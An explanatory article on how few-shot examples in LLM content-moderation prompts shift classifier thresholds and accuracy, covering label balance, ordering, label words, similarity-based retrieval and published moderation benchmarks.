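The models retained the evidence from the description. In Llama 3.2 1B, the middle layers favoured the right answer for nearly every item even when all the examples were labelled "cat", but the upper layers then overrode it. This only roughly fits the explanation that an offset outweighs the evidence, because a standard correction for a model's general preference for one label still left a 40-point gap on the dog-and-cat task.

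### The labels nearest the item

The order of the examples matters as well as their labels. With three positive film reviews followed by one negative, GPT-3 called nearly 90% of the test sentences negative. The last example outweighed the other three, an effect Zhao and colleagues call recency bias. For one set of four examples, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, barely better than guessing, to 93.4% when only the order changed.

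A study of content moderation has since found the same bias. Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, built a classifier for illicit promotion, which includes advertisements for drugs, weapons, gambling and forged documents. They assembled 5,600 texts, half illicit and half benign, with equal numbers of each from Twitter and from search-engine results. They drew the prompt examples from four fifths of the texts and tested on the rest. The prompt defined illicit promotion in a sentence and asked for "illicit" or "benign".

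The researchers started with six small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2B and two versions of Phi-3. They dropped Gemma because it often failed to return either label, and ran most of the later tests on Mistral, which performed best. With randomly chosen examples, the F1 scores of Mistral, Llama and Qwen rose up to 32 examples and then levelled off.

To measure the effect of order, Wu and colleagues kept the same examples in Mistral's prompt and shuffled them repeatedly. The standard deviation of F1 across the shuffles was:

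| Examples in the prompt | Standard deviation of F1 |
|---:|---:|
| 4 | 3.1 points |
| 8 | 4.8 points |
| 16 | 1.5 points |
| 64 | 0.6 points |

Two builders who use the same eight examples in different orders could easily get F1 scores five points apart, but with 64 examples, the order hardly matters as long as the set is shuffled.

The order of the examples still matters if the builder sorts them by label. When Wu and colleagues put all the illicit examples at the end, the false-positive rate rose substantially. When they put the benign examples last, the rate fell, but so did recall. In prompts with 32 or more examples, where shuffling had little effect, grouping the examples by label also reduced accuracy compared with mixing them. The two results are compatible because a random shuffle of 64 examples almost never puts all the illicit ones at the end. A script that loads a file of illicit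 posts and then a file of benign ones always produces a sorted prompt.

Liu found a more extreme effect in a prompt with seven examples labelled "cat" and one correctly labelled "dog". Putting the "dog" example last raised accuracy on dog descriptions from 0% to 100%, while putting it first made no difference. Liu recommends ending a prompt with a correctly labelled example that differs from the rest, but this could introduce a bias toward the last label. A mixed order is safer for a moderation prompt, and the builder can test several such orders.

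### The words used as labels

Part of the offset can come from the label words. *Beyond Performance* (2024) defines label bias as a tendency to give certain answers a higher probability regardless of the input, and lists the choice of label words as one possible cause. A language model tends to favour words that were common in its training text. On the task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Across the topics, the model tended to choose a label word more often if the word was more common on the web (correlation 0.67).

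A classifier that answers "violating" or "benign" could favor the word that was more common in its training data, even before the builder adds any examples. That bias would already affect the zero-shot score, so examples would move the threshold only if they changed the bias. They may do this by repeating both words in the prompt, which makes the model less dependent on how common each was in training.

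Examples can reverse a model's bias toward or against an answer option. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023), the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model chose option C too rarely without examples and too often with five. So a builder who knows how a zero-shot classifier is biased cannot assume that the few-shot version is biased the same way.

The meaning of the label words matters too. Wu and colleagues tried swapping "illicit" and "benign" throughout the examples and, separately, replacing them with neutral symbols such as 0 and 1. With fewer than 16 examples, both changes made Mistral perform worse, since it relied on what the words normally mean. With 32 or more, it did about as well as with the original labels, or slightly better. A prompt with eight examples therefore depends a good deal on its label words, and renaming "violating" to "1" may move its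 threshold.

### Examples that widen what counts as harmful

The text of the examples can also make a classifier flag more posts, even when the labels are balanced. A policy may define illicit promotion in one sentence, but examples about drugs, forged certificates and hacking services show the model how broad the category is. The model may then flag posts that resemble the examples, including some that break no rule.

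Wu and colleagues tested how far examples of one kind of violation help to catch another. They gave Mistral 64 random examples, half illicit and half benign, and measured the share of posts it caught in each of 12 illicit categories. They did this once with a few examples from the category in question and once with none. A selection of the results shows how much the effect varied:

| Category | No examples | Examples of other categories only | Examples including this category |
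|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 51% | 88% | 94% |
| Data theft | 69% | 92% | 96% |
| Hacking | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Gambling | 60% | 67% | 80% |
| Money laundering | 85% | 76% | 91% |
| Illegal advertising | 73% | 63% | 92% |

Mistral detected far more fraud when its prompt included examples, even though none of them contained fraud. The average detection rate across the 12 categories rose from 75% without examples to 83% with examples of other categories, and to 92% when the examples included the category being tested.

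The false-positive rate also rose, from 12% without examples to 16% with them. Using the average recall of 92% with examples, d′ rose from about 1.85 to 2.40 and c fell from 0.25 to −0.20. The examples therefore improved discrimination and lowered the model's threshold for flagging. A single offset cannot explain the whole table, because it would raise recall in every category, whereas examples of other categories lowered recall for money laundering and illegal advertising. The examples seem to have widened the category in some directions and narrowed it in others.

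Another experiment shows that the texts alone can move the threshold. With 32 labelled examples, Mistral flagged 8% of benign posts. When Wu and colleagues removed the labels but kept the texts, it flagged 42%, and F1 fell below the zero-shot level. Without labels, Mistral could not have inferred a base rate from the label mix or repeated the last label. A prompt full of illicit advertisements may have made "illicit" seem the natural answer, and the labels on the benign examples may have been countering that tendency.

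The paper also reports a test on 100,000 unlabelled tweets, with 32 examples chosen for their similarity to each tweet and a sample of 1,000 checked by hand. Recall was 92%, but precision was only 69%. Of the tweets that this classifier flagged and a specialised Twitter classifier did not, 62% were illicit or borderline. The paper presents this as an advantage for discovering new kinds of abuse, which is reasonable if people review the flags. But "borderline" may include posts that a platform would leave up. The same tweets were not classified without examples, so the test can't be used to measure how much of the extra flagging came from the examples.

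### Why random labels can do little harm

A well-known paper, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), seems to contradict all this. It found that replacing the correct labels in prompts with random ones barely reduced performance. The experiments used 16 examples per prompt, 26 datasets, including one on hate speech, and models of up to 175 billion parameters. Random labels lowered performance on classification tasks by 2.6 percentage points on average, and by 0 to 5 points for nearly all the models. If labels matter so little, it is hard to see how six violating examples out of eight could shift the threshold.

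The explanation is that random labels change which label goes with which text but roughly preserve the mix of labels, whereas Zhao, Ahmad and Liu all changed the mix. Min and colleagues gave each possible label an equal chance, so a prompt for a two-label task had eight of each on average. A draw of ten and six would produce an offset of only ln(10/6), or about 0.5, and correctly labelled examples drawn at random vary in the same way. When the researchers instead drew the random labels in their true proportions, performance fell even less. In the formula, wrong pairings might weaken e(x), but they leave b(D) nearly unchanged.

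Some of their results also came from a scoring method that leaves the label mix out. A classifier normally compares how likely each label is after the text. In what the authors call the channel method, the model compares how likely the text is after each label:

log p(text | violating) − log p(text | benign)

By Bayes' rule, this differs from the usual score by log p(violating) − log p(benign), the term that reflects the base rate. But the usual method gave similar results with random labels, so the balanced mix is probably the more important reason.

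Min and colleagues found that examples helped mainly by showing the model the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the format of an answer. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5 to 16 points under the usual method. Removing the labels left performance close to or below the zero-shot level, as in the test on illicit promotion.

The finding has limits, since random labels lowered the score by nearly 14 points in the worst case, GPT-J on a set of financial sentences. Liu compared random labels with uniform ones directly, in a task with four animals as labels. Accuracy was 78–92% with balanced, correct labels, 45–73% with random ones, and 0% when all the examples had the same wrong label.

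### When examples lead to fewer flags

The offset can make the classifier flag more or less. If most of the examples are benign, b(D) is negative, and the classifier should flag less. This can easily happen by accident. On a forum where 5% of posts are violating, a builder who draws eight examples at random from live traffic has a 66% chance of getting a prompt in which every label is "benign".

A one-sided mix of examples can lead a classifier to miss many of the errors it should catch. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly large and recent open model, on judging whether individual steps in a chain of reasoning were correct. For an object-tracking task, the prompt contained 689 labelled steps, 77% of them correct. The model caught only 42 of the 104 incorrect steps in the test, or 40%, while wrongly rejecting about 2% of the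 correct ones. Its overall accuracy was still 85% because most steps were correct.

The labelled steps contained enough information to do better than the prompted model did. Mo and colleagues also gave them to a separate prediction model that used Qwen's internal representation of each step. It caught 93 of the 104 errors while rejecting about 4% of the correct steps. Its d′ was considerably higher than the prompted model's, so a bias toward "correct" was not the prompted model's only problem. Mo and colleagues give no zero-shot result for this task alone, so it is unclear how much the examples themselves reduced the number of errors caught.

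The mix of examples in the prompt almost exactly matched the test, where 77% of the steps were also correct. Xu and colleagues recommend such matching for medical images, and it is sensible when the goal is the highest accuracy. But a content classifier usually has to find rare violations, and a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. For that purpose, a prompt that reflects true prevalence can set the threshold far too high. Szczęsny et al. instead use a method called Class-few-shot, which balances the classes among the examples to improve recall for the rare ones.

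Examples can also reduce flagging when the zero-shot classifier flags too much. For instance, a few well-chosen benign examples might reduce flagging by Llama-3.1-8B, which had high recall and low precision in the *CoPE* comparison. Adding more examples can have a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues increased the number of examples chosen for similarity from 128 to 200, Mistral's recall fell from 95.5% to 94.7% and its false-positive rate fell from 7.3% to 5.8%. d′ stayed at about 3.2, while c rose by 0.10.

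### Whether larger models resist the shift

The label mix alone appears to affect larger models less. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of open models, reports a four-example test on the film-review data that Zhao and colleagues used. The majority label had a weaker effect on larger models than on smaller ones, and on models trained to follow instructions than on those without that training.

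Larger models may nonetheless learn more from the examples. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports that, in tests with 16 examples, reversing some of the labels affected larger models more than smaller ones. This is consistent with the Salamandra result if larger models rely less on how often each label appears and more on which texts it is attached to. If so, a moderation team would find a larger model less sensitive to an unbalanced set of examples but more sensitive to mislabelled ones.

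A model's size doesn't reliably predict how sensitive it is to examples, though. In *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026) gave five small instruction-trained models a single example and asked whether one sentence follows from another. The example's label made no significant difference to Mistral 7B but mattered a great deal to Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger. On a dataset with three possible answers, when Llama saw no example, 14% of its predictions would have had to change to match the true mix of answers. This fell to 0.7% after an example labelled "entailment" and rose to 30% after one labelled "neutral". On the same dataset, Phi-4-mini gave nearly every item the same answer with up to five examples, but with 15 it matched the best model in the study.

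In Liu's tests, uniform labels caused the biggest loss in the largest model, Qwen3-8B. Instruction tuning did not prevent the collapse when the prompt was plain text. Putting the prompt in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's chat format reduced that model's loss to 18 points, but the same step had erratic effects on a Qwen model.

Even large commercial models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed the label mix closely, at least on medical images. Newer models may resist it better. A builder can test this by running the same items through two prompts, one with six violating examples out of eight and one with two out of eight, and comparing the average log-odds scores. If the model treats the share of violating examples as the base rate, the averages should differ by about 2.2.

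## How fixed random and similarity-selected examples work

The offset that examples add to a classifier's scores depends on which examples are in the prompt. A builder can draw one set at random and use it for every post, or choose new examples that resemble each post. Both methods take their examples from an example pool, a collection of posts that people have labelled.

### One random set for every post

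To make a fixed random set, the builder does the following:

1. Choose the number of examples, k, such as eight.
2. Draw k posts at random, either from the whole pool or in equal numbers from each label.
3. Shuffle them once and keep that order.
4. Put the same block of examples before every post.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025), a study of prompts that detect toxic comments, spam and negative reviews, drew equal numbers of examples from each label and averaged the results over three draws. A single draw can be unrepresentative. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), GPT-3's accuracy in classifying film reviews ranged from 86.9% to 95.8% across five random sets of examples.

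### New examples for each post

To reduce this variation, the same paper introduced nearest-neighbour selection, which gives GPT-3 the labelled texts most similar to the one it has to judge. For a content classifier, the steps are:

1. Run every post in the pool through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
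2. Embed the new post in the same way.
3. Rank the pool by cosine similarity to the new post. This is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction.
4. Take the top k posts, or the top k/2 from each label.
5. Put them in order, for instance with the closest last, and place them before the new post.

A simpler method, BM25, replaces the embeddings with a count of shared words that gives more weight to rare ones. It would match two posts that both contain "aimbot" but could miss a paraphrase with no words in common.

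The best order for the selected examples is unclear. Liu and colleagues normally put the closest example first. Putting it last raised GPT-3's score on one set of factual questions from 41.6% to 42.8%, but slightly lowered it on two others. In a classifier, putting an example last may also give its label extra weight.

The embedding model determines what counts as similar. As a check, the GPT-3 researchers labelled film reviews without GPT-3, giving each review the majority label of its three nearest neighbours. With a general-purpose embedding model, the labels were right 50.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. With a model trained to recognise the sentiment of film reviews, they were right 92.5% of the time. A general-purpose model may likewise match a threat with other posts about violence, whether or not they are threats.

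A fixed set also suits prefix caching, in which the server saves its processing of the start of a prompt and reuses it for later requests. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) tested a production moderation system with short guidance notes instead of plain labelled posts. With caching, a compact fixed block took 0.30 seconds per request and retrieved notes took 0.58 seconds. Without caching, the fixed block took 4.90 seconds and retrieved notes took 1.49 seconds.

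### The most typical posts of each class

A builder can also choose a fixed set deliberately instead of at random. For each label, including "safe", *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* averages the embeddings of all the posts with that label and takes the ten posts closest to the average. It then uses the same examples for every post it classifies. This avoids picking unusual posts by chance. However, the most typical violations are probably clear ones, which give the model little information about the boundary between violating and safe posts.

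*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a Meta classifier that retrieves similar examples from a pool of typical ones. The researchers built the pool from prompts for image generators. For each concept, they sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster, then did the same with the unsafe prompts. The pool has about 7,000 examples and covers many kinds of request. For each new prompt, the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones.

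### One offset or a different one for each post

With a fixed set of examples D, the score for each post x is e(x) + b(D), where e(x) is the evidence from the post and b(D) is an offset shared by all posts. If the offset is 0.9, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.9 cancels it. A new draw of examples has a new offset, so the builder has to reset the threshold after replacing them. The offset is only approximately the same for all posts, since even a fixed set can affect some groups of posts more than others, as it did with skin tones in the medical images.

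With similarity-selected examples, the set depends on the post:

score(x) = e(x) + b(D(x))

The program flags a post when e(x) is greater than t − b(D(x)), where t is the threshold. Each post therefore has its own effective threshold, and changing t shifts them all equally without removing the differences. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* that most methods for correcting a model's bias have the same limitation, because they estimate one bias and apply it to every input. Their method estimates a separate correction for each input.

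Varying offsets can still help if they are higher for violating posts than for benign ones. The zero-shot classifier in the earlier worked comparison has a d′ of 3.17 and a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units. If similar examples add offsets with a standard deviation of 1 that are unrelated to the evidence in the post, the scores spread out and d′ falls to 2.84. But if violating posts tend to have violating neighbours, so that the average offset is +0.5 for violating posts and −0.5 for benign ones, d′ rises to 3.28. Here, similar examples improve discrimination only if the two average offsets differ by more than about 0.75.

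The offset also depends on which examples are used, not just how many have each label. On four two-label tasks, Tan and colleagues added one example at a time to a fixed set and estimated how far each addition moved the model's general preference for one of the labels. The preference tended to move further toward the added example's label when the model had assigned that label a lower probability before seeing it. An obvious threat labelled "violating" may therefore change the scores less than a harmless-looking post with the same label.

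### A harmless post with violent neighbours

Suppose the gaming forum prohibits threats. One player writes, "We murdered that team, and we're killing them again tonight." Another writes, "You live on Elm Street, don't you? I'd stop playing if I were you." Without examples in the prompt, the classifier scores the first post −1.5 and the second 0.5, so it correctly flags only the second.

The builder then adds the eight most similar posts from a pool in which nearly all the posts with violent words are real threats. For the harmless post, these are seven threats and one joke about killing a boss. With the formula from the previous section, the offset is ln(7/1), or 1.95, which raises the post's score to 0.45. The real threat contains no violent words, so its examples are three threats and five benign posts about moving house or giving up the game. Its offset is ln(3/5), or −0.51, and its score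 falls to −0.01.

The classifier now gets both posts wrong. It also scores the harmless post higher than the threat, so any threshold low enough to flag the threat would flag the harmless post too. With a fixed set, the classifier could have misclassified one of them, but it would still have scored the threat higher.

One remedy is to add benign near-misses (harmless posts that look like violations) to the pool. If the builder adds a few hundred posts in which players talk about "killing" and "destroying" opponents, the selector might retrieve three threats and five near-misses for the harmless post. Another remedy is to take the four nearest posts from each label, so that the examples are balanced. The table shows the effect of both remedies (all figures are invented).

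| Examples | Harmless post: violating to benign | Score | Real threat: violating to benign | Score |
|---|:---:|---:|:---:|---:|
| None | – | −1.50 | – | 0.50 |
| Eight nearest | 7:1 | 0.45 | 3:5 | −0.01 |
| Eight nearest, near-misses added | 3:5 | −2.01 | 3:5 | −0.01 |
| Four nearest of each label | 4:4 | −1.50 | 4:4 | 0.50 |

With near-misses in the pool, the harmless post scores well below the threshold. The classifier still misses the threat, which scores just below the threshold, but the threat again scores higher than the harmless post, and a threshold of −1 would separate them. The forced balance restores the zero-shot scores, at least according to the formula.

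The formula counts labels and ignores how closely each example resembles the post. In the original pool, the harmless post has only one close benign neighbour, so a forced balance would fill the other three benign places with posts about patches and quests. If each of these had a quarter of a close neighbour's influence, the offset would be ln(4/1.75), or 0.83, and the post would score −0.67. A balanced prompt can therefore still favour "violating" when the pool lacks benign posts similar to the one being judged.

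Something like this may have happened in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*. For the open-weight models, its prompt for hostile content had thirty violating examples and ten safe ones, whether it used typical posts or posts similar to the one being classified, so the formula gives an offset of 1.1 in both cases. Yet with similar examples, the models flagged too many posts, particularly as rude. The safe examples all came from verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets, government bodies and charities. For a crude but harmless joke, the most similar violating examples would have been rude posts, while the most similar safe example might have been a press release.

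Near-misses may also have a larger effect than ordinary benign posts. A model would probably expect a post about murdering the other team to be labeled "violating", and in experiments by Tan and colleagues, less expected labels moved the scores further. This can make the classifier miss real threats. If a blunt threat scores 0.8 without examples and the retrieved examples are two threats and six jokes, its score falls to −0.3. The builder should therefore add real threats in the same slang along with the near-misses.

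People also need to label the near-misses by hand, because posts that resemble known violations can be harmful even if moderators left them up. The same benchmark includes 1,000 such posts from the social network Bluesky, each the closest unflagged match to a post that Bluesky had labelled as harmful. Human annotators judged 34.6% of them unsafe.

Forcing a balance between violating and benign examples discards the information in the neighbours' labels. If seven of a post's eight nearest neighbours are violating, and the pool has plenty of benign posts of the same kind, the post is probably violating too. A forced balance makes most sense when the pool is uneven or when the embedding model matches posts by topic rather than by whether they break the rule.

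### When the model copies a neighbour's label

An example that closely resembles the item being classified can have a disproportionate influence on the answer. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that models tend to repeat the label of such an example, which they call the copying effect. To measure it, they included among the examples an exact copy of the product review being classified, with either the right or the wrong label. The table shows how often each model's answer matched the copy's label.

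| Model | Copy had the right label | Copy had the wrong label |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 94.2% | 81.7% |

Min and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels does little harm, but they also chose the examples at random, so the examples rarely resembled the item being classified. When Lyu and colleagues gave GPT-J the item's nearest neighbours instead, random labels made it significantly less accurate than correct labels did.

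Adding more examples does not necessarily weaken the effect. Wu and colleagues placed one correctly labelled copy of each post among up to 127 unrelated examples. Mistral, Llama and Phi-3-small still classified almost every post correctly, but Qwen became less accurate in the longest prompts. Because the copy's label was always correct, the test shows that most of these models can find and use a single close example, but not that a wrong label would mislead them as often.

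Newer models may rely less on copying. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models prompts in which copying the closest example and following the stated rules led to different answers. For instance, the rules might define "-or" as the ending for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many". The prompt gave "zud-or-um" as the form for one big zud, and the model had to choose the form for many big wugs. Following the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the example's endings gives "wug-or-um". Six models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three were in between.

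Pythia-12B copied, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B followed the rules, so size did not explain the difference. A moderation prompt can contain a similar conflict, between a written policy and a similar post whose label contradicts it, but these results come from invented word endings and may not apply to moderation. A builder can test how a particular model handles this conflict by giving it copies of posts with the wrong labels.

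Even an older model does not always copy the labels of the similar examples it is given. In the film-review test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-3 was right 92.0% of the time with three examples chosen by the general-purpose embedding model, although the majority label of those examples was right only about half the time. A language model can easily judge sentiment from the text alone, so the examples had less influence. Copying is likely to matter more for posts on which the model is unsure.

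Copying the label of a similar example is useful when the labels are accurate and most new posts have a close match in the pool. Spammers repost the same advertisement with small changes, so a model that copies the label of last week's version will catch this week's. The builder can also respond to a new scam by adding a few labelled instances to the pool. Chen and colleagues say that this takes effect within minutes or hours, while retraining a model takes days or weeks.

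They also tested how a denser pool affects performance on prompts unlike those in the classifier's training data. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.235 with no examples from the new source to 0.501 with 212 and 0.677 with 1,691. These figures are averages over the original prompts and eight disguised versions of each. The gains may be larger than a forum could expect, because the safe prompts in one of the two new datasets were all captions from a single photo collection, so a neighbour written in the same style would nearly always have had the right label.

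When the pool contains mistakes, the model may copy those too. Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the pool and removed the written explanations that normally accompany the examples. The classifier then changed its answer to "unsafe" for 99.5% of the safe prompts it had judged correctly, but changed its answer to "safe" for only 12.3% of the unsafe prompts it had judged correctly. They attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which left the model with its own knowledge of unsafe content. If that holds for other classifiers, benign posts mislabelled as violating will cause many false positives, while violations mislabelled as benign will cause fewer misses. However, their model was trained to base its answers on retrieved examples, and reversing every label is far more drastic than having a few wrong ones.

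Example pools built from past moderation decisions often contain wrong labels. When annotators reviewed 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful, they judged 83.7% of them unsafe, so about one in six violating examples could have the wrong label by their reading of the policy. Labelling errors are probably most common among borderline posts, which similarity selection is also most likely to retrieve when the new post is borderline.

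A pool that contains only violations is even worse, and a moderation team can easily end up with one if it archives only the posts it removes. Every post, including one about a fishing quest, then retrieves eight examples labelled "violating". The model has no benign label to copy, and the uniform labels may lead it to treat "violating" as the only possible answer, as happened with "cat" in *In-Context Fixation*. The team can't balance the examples until it adds benign posts to the pool.

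## What comparisons of random and similar examples found

Choosing examples for their similarity to the content being classified has had mixed results. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, it led to about twice as many false positives as using a fixed set of typical examples. Sun and Zhang found that retrieving similar material helped a production system catch more violations with few extra false positives. In a bachelor's thesis, *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, Bateni (2026) found that similar examples beat random ones in every comparison. When Zhang and colleagues mixed several kinds of harm in one task, similar examples did better in short prompts and random ones did better in long prompts.

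### Typical, random and similar examples on Bluesky

The most detailed comparison uses ModerationBench, a collection of 4,000 Bluesky posts, many of them with images. Two researchers judged every post by Bluesky's label definitions, and disagreements that they could not settle went to a third. The posts form four sets of 1,000:

| Set | Source of the posts | Unsafe |
|---|---|---:|
| Random | everything posted from March to December 2025 | 2.4% |
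| Moderated | posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful | 83.7% |
| Near-moderated | unlabelled posts that closely resemble the moderated ones | 34.6% |
| Safe | verified accounts of organisations | 0% |

(The paper also gives 2.7% for the random set, but its recall figures fit 24 unsafe posts, or 2.4%.)

In the few-shot tests, the researchers gave ten models a short definition of each label and ten examples per label. The examples were either random, typical of the label or similar to the post being classified. Across the models, the false-positive rate on the random posts was 13.6% with typical examples, 17.2% with random examples and 28.7% with similar examples.

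The share of random posts flagged varied widely between models. Gemma 3 flagged 28% with typical examples and 55% with similar ones, while Llama 4 flagged 23% and 49%. Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of two closed models in the test, flagged less than 6% with each of the three kinds of example.

About half of the extra false positives were harmless posts that the models called rude, which rose from 523 with typical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. Gemma 3 also called 176 harmless posts sexual with similar examples, up from 30 with typical ones. The researchers suspect that similar examples led several models to rely on superficial features of the text or image. Typical examples may have caused fewer false positives because they are clear violations, which suggest a narrower category than borderline examples do.

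F1 also fell sharply with similar examples, but the drop is little evidence of how well the model separated unsafe posts from safe ones. With only 24 unsafe posts in the set, a model that catches all of them has an F1 of at most 0.16 if it flags 28% of posts, and below 0.09 if it flags 55%. The researchers point out that nearly all the extra flags were false positives, but this was inevitable, because catching every unsafe post would add at most 2.4 percentage points to the flagging rate. Recall could have risen considerably at the same time.

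### Typical examples in place of a detailed policy

The same researchers compared typical examples with a written policy of about 3,000 words, which contained label definitions, Bluesky's community guidelines and detailed rules for applying the labels. On the random posts, Gemma 4 caught 16 of the 24 unsafe posts with the policy and 22 with typical examples, so its recall rose from 0.67 to 0.92. The number of safe posts it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 22 to about 49, and its precision fell from 0.42 to 0.31. GPT-5.6 Terra caught 14 unsafe posts with the policy and 21 with typical examples, and wrongly flagged about 31 and 57 safe posts. Gemini 3.5 caught 16 unsafe posts with either prompt.

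A difference of six or seven posts is too small for a reliable d′. The near-moderated set is more informative, since it contains about 346 unsafe posts. The false-positive rates, d′ and c in this table are calculated from the published recall, precision and flagging rates:

| Model | Prompt | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 88% | 16% | 2.2 | −0.1 |
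| Gemma 4 | Typical examples | 98% | 22% | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 86% | 18% | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Typical examples | 95% | 29% | 2.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 87% | 12% | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Typical examples | 88% | 12% | 2.4 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.6 mostly became more likely to flag posts. Gemma 4 also became more likely to flag posts, but it got better at distinguishing unsafe posts from safe ones too. Gemini hardly changed in either respect.

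However, this comparison does not measure the effect of adding examples alone, because the researchers removed the guidelines and detailed rules to make room for them. The matching zero-shot prompt contains only the label definitions. The models flagged more posts with that prompt than with any fuller version of the policy, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rate. If Gemma 4 followed this pattern, it would have flagged about as many random posts with the definitions alone as it did with the typical examples, so the examples may not have lowered its threshold at all.

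Some of the additional false positives probably occurred because the prompt left out the detailed rules. On the moderated set, Gemma 4 judged 27 posts safe with the full policy but unsafe with typical examples, and human annotators had judged 22 of them safe. Many contained mild profanity or insults. The detailed rules allow crude language that does not attack a person or group, but ten examples of rude posts do not show this exception.

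The way the researchers combined the models' answers can also turn a modest difference in false positives between two sets of examples into a large one. Open-weight models could not fit all the examples into one prompt, so the researchers used three calls per post, one each for sexual, graphic and hostile content, and counted the post as unsafe if any call flagged it. If the calls' errors were independent, a false positive rate of 5% per call would give a combined rate of 14%, and a rate of 11% would give 30%.

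The three calls cannot explain the difference between typical and similar examples, since the open-weight models made three calls for both. But they may explain part of the change in Gemma 4, which needed only one call for the written policy. They probably do not explain the change in GPT-5.6, because the paper describes them only for open-weight models.

Examples also made moderation slower and more expensive. Labeling the whole benchmark with Gemini cost $41 with the full policy, $113 with typical examples and $494 with similar ones. Gemma 4's average time per post rose from about 1 second with the full policy to 15 seconds with similar examples. Google's safety filter blocked up to 11.4% of requests about the moderated posts when prompts contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when prompts contained only written instructions. A builder who uses a commercial model has to decide how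 to treat blocked posts, because counting them as benign would lower recall.

### Where similar material helped

Sun and Zhang obtained a much better result by retrieving guidance notes. An automated process condensed about 300,000 labelled cases into 105,000 notes. A typical note describes when it applies, a mistake models have made in such cases and the correct decision, and some notes also include an abstract example. The notes are closer to rules than to examples, so plain labelled posts might not have the same effect.

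The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 934 violating and 566 benign items. Every prompt listed the system's safety categories. One version had no notes, one had random notes, and one had a fixed summary of the 100 notes that the system had retrieved most often in the past. The last had the ten notes that best matched the item. Counting any unsafe category as a flag gives these results, with d′ and c calculated from the two rates:

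| Notes in the prompt | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95.7% | 6.4% | 3.24 | −0.10 |
| Random | 90.9% | 4.4% | 3.04 | 0.19 |
| Fixed summary | 94.7% | 5.2% | 3.24 | 0.00 |
| Retrieved | 98.8% | 7.1% | 3.73 | −0.39 |

The fixed summary raised the classifier's threshold for flagging items but did not change how well it separated violating items from benign ones. The classifier flagged nine fewer violating items and seven fewer benign ones, a shift small enough to be chance. Random notes raised the threshold more and made the separation slightly worse. Perhaps the classifier was more likely to answer "benign" when the listed rules did not fit the item, but the study did not test this.

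Retrieved notes lowered the threshold and also improved discrimination. The classifier caught 29 more violating items than without them and flagged only four more benign ones. Under the equal-spread formula, lowering the threshold without notes until recall reached 98.8% would have produced a false-positive rate of about 16%, or 92 benign items instead of 40.

Sun and Zhang's main measure counts an answer as correct only if the model names the exact category. Accuracy on that measure rose from 46.7% without notes to 82.1% with retrieved ones. Most of the improvement came from better sorting among the categories, as balanced accuracy at separating violating from benign content rose only from 94.7% to 95.9%. Random notes raised category accuracy to 57.0% even though recall and discrimination got worse. So a forum may learn very little about how many violations a classifier will catch from a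 claim that examples nearly doubled its accuracy.

Category accuracy rose from 65.8% with one retrieved note to 82.1% with ten, then fell to 79.2% with thirty. Retrieval also improved category accuracy in three other models, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 67.6% to 90.4%, but the researchers did not report recall or false-positive rates for those models.

The notes helped partly because they contained decisions the model could not have guessed. For example, the platform treats a rhetorical question about whether drugs are always bad as a violation, but without notes the model called it benign. Retrieval also caused errors like the one with the violent gaming post. When someone wrote about crying at their desk from exhaustion without anyone noticing, the system retrieved notes on mental-health risks, and the model treated ordinary sadness as a warning sign.

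Bateni's thesis used actual labelled examples. It tested three small models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short English texts generated mostly from templates, 69% of them hateful. Many of the non-hateful texts closely resemble hate speech, such as statements that quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Each prompt contained four hateful and four non-hateful examples in alternating order.

Bateni measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. Across all models and prompts, it averaged 80.7% without examples, 81.4% with random ones and 90.0% with similar ones. Random examples changed it by −4.5 to +3.8 points, depending on the model and the definition of hate speech in the prompt. Similar examples always raised it, by 1.5 to 14.5 points.

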